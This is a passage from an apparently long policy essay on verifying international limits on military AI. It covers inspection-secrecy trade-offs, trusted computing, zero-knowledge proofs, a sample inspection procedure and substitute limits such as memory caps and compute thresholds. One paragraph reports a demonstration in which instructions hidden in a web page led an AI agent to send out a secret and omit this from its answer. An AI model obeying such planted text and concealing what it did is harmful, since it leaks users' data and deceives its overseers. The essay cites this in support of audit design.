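Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict is the main reason rival states so seldom limit their weapons. In their model, one state may secretly arm, and the other can respond by arming too or by attacking. Inspections raise *τ*, the chance that the second state detects cheating in any one period. Below some level, *τ*min, secret arming is worth the risk. But inspections also teach the second state things it could use in a war. Above some level, *τ*max, it has learned so much that it would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. If spies and satellites can't do the job alone, a deal is possible only when

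*τ*min ≤ *τ*max.

Suppose inspectors need a 40% chance of detecting cheating to deter it, and component lists and network diagrams give them only 15%. If the only way to reach 40% is to hand over weights that would let the rival hide from every recogniser, no inspection agreement will be acceptable to both sides.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Enough access would expose cheating at once, so a deal would leave neither side militarily worse off, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

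The conflict between access and secrecy is more severe when the evidence is kept in the same place as other sensitive secrets. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for Iraq's banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The office was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed these visits, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

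States may also want to hide their weaknesses from inspectors. In 1933 Britain's First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how far military stocks had run down. An army whose recognition system fails in fog would have a similar reason to refuse a live test, even if the system had no general capabilities.

In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It later settled for monitoring one factory, Votkinsk, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

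Software makes a compromise harder because installing a model can take minutes, and Coe and Vaynman find that the faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival has to watch it. The evidence that the recogniser is narrow is also in the same file as the military secret. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement, and that rivals who expect deception sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive checks. A state may therefore become willing to negotiate over access it had refused.

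### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that the conflict between inspection and secrecy can reinforce itself. His example is a US–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs, but the reasoning also applies to a rule that fielded military AI systems be narrow. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which renews the fear of spying.

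Better analysis may not help protect secrets, because tools that find violations in compliance data can also find other sensitive information. The inspected state also has to consider what future tools might extract from records its rival keeps today.

The log of hashes suggested earlier for tracking the recogniser's updates could give away secrets, because every entry has a date. If a rival works out which versions belong to which sector and sees three updates for one sector in a week, it might guess that its new camouflage there is working. The owner could publish entries in monthly batches, but then an illegal update could go unnoticed for up to a month.

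Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The answer on compliance should be technically and institutionally separable from everything else inspectors might learn, not just protected by a promise to ignore secrets. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Technical experts should also measure how much leaks when inspectors repeat queries or combine the answers with other data. Daley cites work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but regards it as conjecture that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a state. Filterability also can't limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Daley expects filterability to slow the loop but not break it.

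### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the obligation being verified. In challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. These measures work when the secrets and the evidence are in different places, but logging off the computers in an inspection of an AI system would leave inspectors little to examine.

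The fusion platform suits this approach best. Its owner could load invented drone reports, blank the maps and replace server names in the network diagram with codes, and the inspector could still follow each connection to its end. The inspector should write some of the reports, though, because the owner's reports might never trigger a rarely used call.

Managed access works poorly for model weights, because hiding part of a model changes how it behaves. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Such access helps inspectors, but it also exposes more secrets, which is why owners refuse it.

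### Equipment that both sides trust

The owner and the inspector each distrust equipment supplied by the other, because it could leak the owner's secrets or give the inspector false readings. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design for monitoring devices. The owner could then scan the devices and take some apart at random.

For analysing secret data, they describe a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers in a room that both sides secure. The inspectors supply, guard and operate the computers to prevent tampering. The owner controls the space around them, blocks radio signals, watches the operators and searches people as they leave to prevent leaks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on data centres, adds the precautions of repeating the computation on several kinds of machine and wiping the machines'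 memory.

### Sealed computing environments

Confidential computing is meant to do the same job with a chip instead of a guarded room. It uses the isolated part of a processor described earlier for attestation. The owner encrypts its weights, the inspector encrypts its questions, and only a program that both have read can decrypt them. The chip runs the program and signs the result, and neither side sees what the other encrypted.

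Evaluators have already tried this with commercial models. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, and an article in Lawfare argued that others could apply the same approach at scale today. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions, with partners including OpenMined and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The aim was to keep the questions out of later models' training.

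Those partners had no reason to attack the chip, but a rival state would. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related functions. Manufacturers typically can't fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory.

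A program that releases only "pass" or "fail" gives away at most one bit of information, but the inspector can choose questions that make that bit useful. For example, if a question shows the inspector's own camouflaged tank and "tank" is scored as the right answer, the result could help show whether the camouflage works. If the owner reads the questions in advance to prevent this, the owner can train the recogniser to fail them.

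### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner would commit to one set of weights, for instance by publishing a hash, and run the model on its own computer. The owner would then send the inspector the model's answers with a proof that those weights produced them. The owner would never have to share the weights, and the inspector wouldn't need to trust the owner's computer.

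In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe a system that proves a language model's entire computation. Most of them work at Lagrange Labs, the company developing the system. Proofs for language models have typically taken thousands of times as long as running the model. That is impractical for large models, but the recogniser is small. If it answers 1,000 questions in 10 seconds, a proof taking 5,000 times as long would be done in about 14 hours.

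Such a proof covers only the answers the model gave. An inspector who wants to add noise to the weights or train the model on worked examples would need proofs of those steps too. Confirming that a munition in service runs the same weights takes a separate check. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that checking an AI's output can itself expose sensitive data. Ideally a proof would be both short and private, but the paper cites known limits on short proofs for some computations that consult an outside source, even without a privacy requirement.

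### One test of the recogniser

The recogniser can run on an ordinary computer, so the parties could use a guarded room instead of relying on a sealed chip. A visit might go as follows.

1. The parties agree on the testing program, the pass mark and the 50 kinds of task. The inspectors write 1,000 picture questions and some worked examples, keep them secret, and give the owner a hash so that they can't swap them later.
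2. The inspectors choose a munition from stock. After a check for hidden memory, the owner's technicians copy everything stored on it to a drive while the inspectors watch. The drive stays with the owner until it enters the room.
3. The inspectors bring three cheap computers from each of two makers. The owner picks one of each to take apart, and the test runs on another of each. If the two results differ, the visit doesn't count.
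4. The computers run inside a shielded room whose walls and door the owner controls. The program questions the recogniser and the two reference models, retests any doubtful kinds, trains copies on the worked examples and tests again. It always takes the same time, so its duration reveals nothing.
5. The program prints a hash of its verdict combined with a long random number, which fixes the verdict without revealing it. The owner then reads the questions and confirms that they match the first hash and contain no camouflaged tanks. Only after that does the program release the verdict.
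6. The inspectors leave with one word, "pass" or "fail", and a hash of the memory they tested. The owner destroys the drive and the computers.

The inspectors can trust the machine because they bought and guarded it, and the owner can trust it because it never leaves the room and can't communicate with anything outside. Neither side needs to trust the other's chips. In step 5, the owner must accept or reject the questions before it knows whether it passed, so it gains little from a false objection.

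A one-word result doesn't much help an honest owner whose system fails, because it doesn't identify the kind of task that caused the problem. The program could also release a score from 0 to 20 for each of the 50 kinds, about 220 bits in total. The recogniser's weights are 3 million numbers of 8 bits each, or 24 million bits. The owner could probably release the scores safely, provided it had approved the questions first.

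This procedure wouldn't suit the intrusion tool, because its testers need to read its answers and change their approach, and a human who does that learns how the tool attacks. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer inspectors, or using AI agents whose memory the owner could wipe afterwards. But an AI inspector could also leak secrets. In a demonstration in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), instructions hidden in a web page tricked an agent into sending out a secret and omitting this from its final answer. The system in that paper declares every outgoing message before sending it, so the user can find the leak later. It is designed for commercial use, but an inspected state could use the same kind of record for the audit Daley wants.

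### Designs made for data centres

Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods in their 2025 report until research and construction have advanced substantially. Trusted clusters and tamper-proof enclosures, for example, are unfinished. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation.

They also acknowledge that their designs may not cover the development of small, narrow models. A power meter can expose a huge undeclared training run but would miss a technician copying a file to a munition. Chip features and network taps might track every copy of large language models such as those the fusion platform calls.

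Whistleblowing also works better when more people know about a project. GPT-4's published credits list 287 contributors at OpenAI. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. For a cyber unit in which five people know what the intrusion tool contains, the chance would be 5%.

The guarded room is easier to adapt, since the recogniser needs only a few cheap computers. Choosing which munitions to inspect is harder. A data centre stays in one place, and a rival may already have counted its buildings from orbit. To pick munitions at random, though, inspectors need a list of all of them, and a rival would learn from the list how many the owner has. Leaving out the locations would help, but the inspectors would still learn where the chosen munitions were when they went to collect them.

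## Whether easier-to-check limits should replace narrowness limits

The guarded-room test would give inspectors a one-word verdict on one munition while exposing some secret information. A negotiator could reasonably ask whether a different limit would provide more assurance and expose less.

### The case for replacement

Under Nitze's standard, which Mittelsteadt quotes, verification must detect a serious breach in time to respond. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) says that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying.

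A limit that covers less of what a rival fears can be more useful than one that covers more, if breaches are easier to detect. Suppose a state gains one unit of advantage by cheating unnoticed and loses three if caught. On average, it benefits from cheating whenever the chance of detection is below 25%. A narrowness rule might cover everything a rival fears about general AI, but if inspectors would catch a breach only 10% of the time, the state cheats and the rule achieves nothing. A cap on on-board memory might cover only a third of what the rival fears, but if the chance of detection is 80%, the state complies. These numbers are invented, and states sometimes obey rules for other reasons.

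Breaking a narrowness rule leaves few outward signs. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon may look like a "dumb" one of the same kind, and that an observer may see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm behind them. They suggest regulating features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and warhead. If states fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check.

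### Distinguishability and integration

Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more when integration is high, because many other weapons and products rely on the same technology. Agreements are hardest to reach when distinguishability is low and integration is high.

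Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Moscow refused the inspections Washington wanted. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, and the two sides agreed to limits without on-site inspections. With satellites, the distinction became harder to make. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

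AI software has both problems, since the same few megabytes of weights could classify lorries for a toll company or for a loitering munition, and companies throughout industry already use neural networks. A narrowness rule also adds a distinction that Vaynman and Volpe's scheme doesn't cover. After inspectors establish that a system is military, they still have to determine whether it is permitted or forbidden, and both kinds may run on the same chip.

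Daley places large AI training clusters somewhere between silo-based missiles and biotechnology. They are fairly easy to find because they have thousands of chips and need power, cooling and networking. But a cluster may also serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work, and inspectors who examine its use could learn about all of them. The small computer inside the recogniser is much closer to biotechnology, because the same module could go into a farm robot.

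Weapons platforms also vary in how easy they are to identify. A warship or a long-range missile is hard to mistake for anything civilian, but a hobby quadcopter carrying a grenade looks much like one carrying a camera. Limits on platforms therefore work better for large, expensive weapons than for small, cheap ones.

States could also design permitted AI to be easier to distinguish from prohibited AI. Lamberth and Scharre suggest storing approved code in read-only memory or building it into a chip made for one application. If the recogniser's weights were part of the chip's circuits, a software update could not replace them, though inspectors would still have to check that the munition had no other processor. The drawback is that nobody could retrain the recogniser in the field, as Project Maven's staff did with theirs.

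### Five substitutes

The table compares a narrowness limit with five alternatives. The last column shows which part of the worry about general AI each would still address.

| Limit | What inspectors observe | After a software update | Secrets exposed | Worry still covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowness | Weights, test results, records | Finding may lapse | Potentially the whole model | All of it, in principle |
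| Cap on memory and processing | Chips in sampled units | Holds | Board design | General-purpose models carried on board |
| No data link after launch | Antennas, receivers, sockets | Holds, unless software can retune a receiver | Navigation equipment | Remote models directing a weapon in flight |
| Cap on numbers, range or payload | Counts, dimensions, test flights | Holds | Stock levels, bases | None directly, but it limits the damage |
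| Traceable human order | Command logs, weapon-release controls | Fails if the control is software | Command routines, targets | Machines deciding to use force |
| Declared training runs | Chips, power, usage records | Misses small updates and copies | Pace and location of AI work | Arrival of new large models |

### Limits on the munition

A memory cap would rely on the size calculations described earlier. A software update can't add memory, so a munition's passing result would hold until someone changed its electronics or models became smaller. Under a 64 MB cap, the 0.24 GB model from the earlier comparison would only have to shrink by a factor of four to fit.

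A ban on data links would close a gap in the cap, because a munition with little memory could still take orders from a remote model. Inspectors could check both limits by taking apart a few randomly chosen units, without reading any weights or writing any test questions. For munitions, this pair of limits is the best argument for replacing narrowness limits. The recogniser's 8 GB of memory would exceed the cap, so its owner would have to fit a smaller computer.

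A ban on data links conflicts with rules that keep a person in control. Once a munition without a receiver is in the air, nobody can call it back or approve its choice of target. Any human order would have to come before launch and might specify only an area and a type of vehicle. A treaty with both rules would need to state whether such an order counts as human control.

Caps on numbers, range and payload are the easiest to check, and software hardly affects these quantities because a better model doesn't add fuel or enlarge a warhead. Better software can still make each munition more effective. If an update raised the hit rate from 30% to 60%, a permitted stock of 500 would produce 300 hits instead of 150. The parties could set the cap lower to allow for this, but they would have to guess how much the software might improve. Small drones are also harder to count, since a state can buy civilian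 ones and arm them later.

### A traceable human order

Lamberth and Scharre also consider rules on how an AI system behaves, whatever algorithm it uses. They compare these with rules against bombing cities, which restricted how air forces used bombers without banning the aircraft. An agreement might specify how an autonomous naval vessel must act near other ships, and other navies could watch whether it complied. However, an update can change the behaviour quickly, and rivals can't observe some behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of AI in nuclear command and control.

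A rule that a person must order every use of force has the second weakness, because the rival can see the strike but not who decided on it. Inspectors would have to trace the instruction back to its source, using the method of open and closed zones described earlier. They would also need the logs, which might show which targets the commander considered and how long each approval took. The rule would be most likely to remain effective after updates if the release control were a separate piece of hardware that no model could operate.

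Requiring human oversight addresses one part of the worry about general AI. Fujimoto and Benz argue that such oversight remains critical until states agree on formal definitions of the AI capabilities they want to prohibit. They suggest that each state might even do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge. They cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 declared his warning system's report of five American missiles a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

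As with Maven's one-page briefs, though, the person may only be approving what a model recommended. The system would still comply, and it would be hard to tell from a log whether this had happened.

For the intrusion tool, the parties would first have to decide whether breaking into a network counts as force. If it does, they would have to decide whether one order at the start covers the thousands of steps that follow.

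### Training runs and computing power

Daley's worked example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run secretariat would compare these with lists of chips and data from other monitoring, and would ask for access if something didn't match. The agreement would only give each side warning, without capping what either could build.

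*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect undeclared training runs or data centres. Some need no permission, such as looking for waste heat from satellites, monitoring electricity use and following customs records. Others need access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers, or special features in the chips. The paper says a state could evade the methods that need no permission by putting a data centre underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, building it inside a power station or using older chips.

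Large training runs are much easier to detect than the work that turns a model into a military tool. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations to train. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, such a run takes about 3,200 chips for 90 days. By the Commission's approximation, fine-tuning the intrusion tool on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly three hours on one chip, which satellites would not detect.

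Baker is cautiously optimistic about checking large training runs. He thinks preparation could reduce the main foreseeable problems to a level that was manageable in nuclear arms control. States would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and an early verification system that, even if incomplete, has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly later. He points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose their civil nuclear sites, and that Washington and Moscow shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But his estimate that inspections would be affordable assumes that ordinary chips can't be used to get around the rules.

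Lamberth and Scharre explain that control works best during training because a finished model is easy to copy and takes far less computing to run than to train. Open-source equivalents of GPT-3 appeared 14 months after the original. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model, but someone leaked it on 4chan. A rival could therefore learn from a declaration that a new general-purpose model exists without learning which weapons now use it.

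Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing power only for military AI. They expect this to harm civilian innovation less than a limit on all AI would, and they call for equipment in all participating countries to monitor the computing used to develop military AI. Their argument depends on risk rising with computing power more reliably in military systems than in AI generally. They describe this as a hypothesis and propose testing it through research on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning.

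A limit on training compute may be a poor replacement for narrowness limits. A vehicle recogniser needs very little training but could guide a weapon that kills people, whereas a language model that plans the delivery of spare parts needs a great deal. The limit would also have to specify whose compute counts. If it counts only what the armed force uses, the intrusion tool adds just three hours on one chip. If it also counts the training of the base model, inspectors have to find out where the tool came from, which is one of the hard problems that replacing narrowness limits was supposed to avoid.

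### What the substitutes miss

The alternative limits work best on systems whose narrowness was already easiest to check. The recogniser is a small device that inspectors can take apart, copy and test, and three of the five alternatives apply to it directly. The fusion platform has no launch, range or payload to limit, and a memory cap low enough to exclude general-purpose models would make most data centres unusable. A rule could require a human order before anyone acts on the platform's rankings, but the platform could still call any language model. The intrusion tool runs on ordinary computers, and a declaration might have recorded the training of Larch-7B but not the copy the cyber unit downloaded.

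Efficiency gains weaken two of the alternatives, the training-compute threshold and the memory cap. Daley says computing power isn't "a permanent proxy" for capability, because better algorithms can let a training run below the threshold produce a model that the threshold was meant to cover. A model can also gain abilities without a new training run by using more computing on each answer. As small models improve, more capable models will fit under the memory cap. The parties could revise the numbers every year, but a lower training threshold would cover more laboratories, and a lower memory cap would prohibit more munitions that were legal when their owners bought them.

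Replacing narrowness limits would also mean losing a rule that a state can apply at home. A defence ministry could write the rule into its contracts and demand training records from suppliers. The US ban on DeepSeek's models works this way, without foreign inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre find that a rule's legal status seems to matter little to its success. The bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines have no formal inspections, and the superpowers showed restraint in deploying neutron bombs without a formal agreement.

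But these examples support an unverified narrowness rule less than they seem to. Lamberth and Scharre think restraint usually lasts because each side fears the other will respond in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states, which concluded that unilateral restraint is rare. Fear of a response prevents a breach only if the other side can detect it. Cluster munitions leave fragments and unexploded bomblets on the ground, but a general-purpose model inside a targeting system may leave nothing that an enemy could recognise. An unverified rule might therefore limit what a ministry buys without reassuring rival states.

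### The expectation of cheating

Some critics expect any version of these limits to fail. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. They also think an agreement would slow the United States and help China, which they consider behind in some areas, catch up.

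On verification, they argue that the same model can draft a legal document in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". They say Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this passage and that they edited it. The argument is a fair objection to limits on how states use software, and it supports the case against relying on narrowness. It doesn't apply to a cap on range or payload, because a munition with more fuel does change the inventory.

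The Versailles arms limits failed for a different reason. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other parties knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to act. Better verification would not have helped, and an easily checked limit would be no safer than a narrowness rule if nobody responded to a breach.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled people. That policy doesn't need China's consent or give Chinese inspectors access to American systems. But it requires the United States to know where the chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg's own examples show how hard that is. Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. If these cases count against monitoring chips under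 a treaty, they also count against export controls.

The Lawfare article is less pessimistic. It argues that verifying how AI behaves is possible but not trivial, and is more like arms control than making sure a child brushes their teeth.

### Combining limits

States can adopt more than one rule. Wasil and colleagues describe a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. If three methods each had an independent 50% chance of catching a breach, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because one trick can defeat several methods at once. For instance, an underground data centre full of old chips would be harder both to see from orbit and to find in customs records.

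A treaty could keep the narrowness rule and add the physical limits as separate obligations. An undeclared radio or a second memory chip would then be a breach even if inspectors couldn't prove that the munition had used a general-purpose model. A munition that met the limits could be presumed narrow until the next review of the memory cap. The treaty shouldn't extend that presumption to the fusion platform or the intrusion tool, since neither would have passed a test that gives any evidence about its models.

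Each added check also gives the rival more information. Daley's concern about combining data applies here, because a rival who knows the number of munitions, the design of their computers and the pace of AI training could infer more than any one of those records shows. Checking the memory cap and the link ban would reveal relatively little more, because one inspection of the same few dismantled munitions can cover both. Logs of human orders would reveal much more, and they would be most sensitive during a war.
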